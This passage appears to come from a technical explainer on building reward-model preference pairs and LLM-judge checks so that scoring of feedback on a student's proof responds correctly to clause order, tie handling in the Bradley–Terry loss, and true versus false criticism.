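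Retraining needs several kinds of pairs, so that the reward model learns when order should matter:

| Pair | Situation | Which should score higher |
|---|---|---|
| "Although the proof is elegant, step three fails" and "Step three fails, although the proof is elegant" | Any | Neither |
| "The proof is elegant, but step three fails" and the same clauses swapped | The student asks whether the proof is valid | Fault as main point |
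| The same two sentences | The student knows about step three and asks whether the approach is worth saving | Praise as main point |
| "The proof is elegant, but step three fails" and "The proof is elegant, but I'm not sure step three works" | Step three fails | Direct criticism |
| The same two sentences | Step three is sound | Hedged criticism |

The Bradley–Terry loss has no label for a tie, but a developer can include each tied pair twice with opposite labels. If d is the score gap, the combined loss is −log σ(d) − log σ(−d), which is lowest when d = 0. The training data should also include pairs that contrast a true criticism with a false one. Otherwise, the reward model might reduce the loss by becoming less sensitive to criticism in general.

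The easiest option for a model judge is to warn it to ignore clause order but still consider which point the sentence presents as the main one. Evaluators would still need to swap the order of the candidates. They could use the pairs in the last table to test whether the warning works. A judge that has overcorrected would treat the "but" sentences as equal even when the student's question favours one of them.
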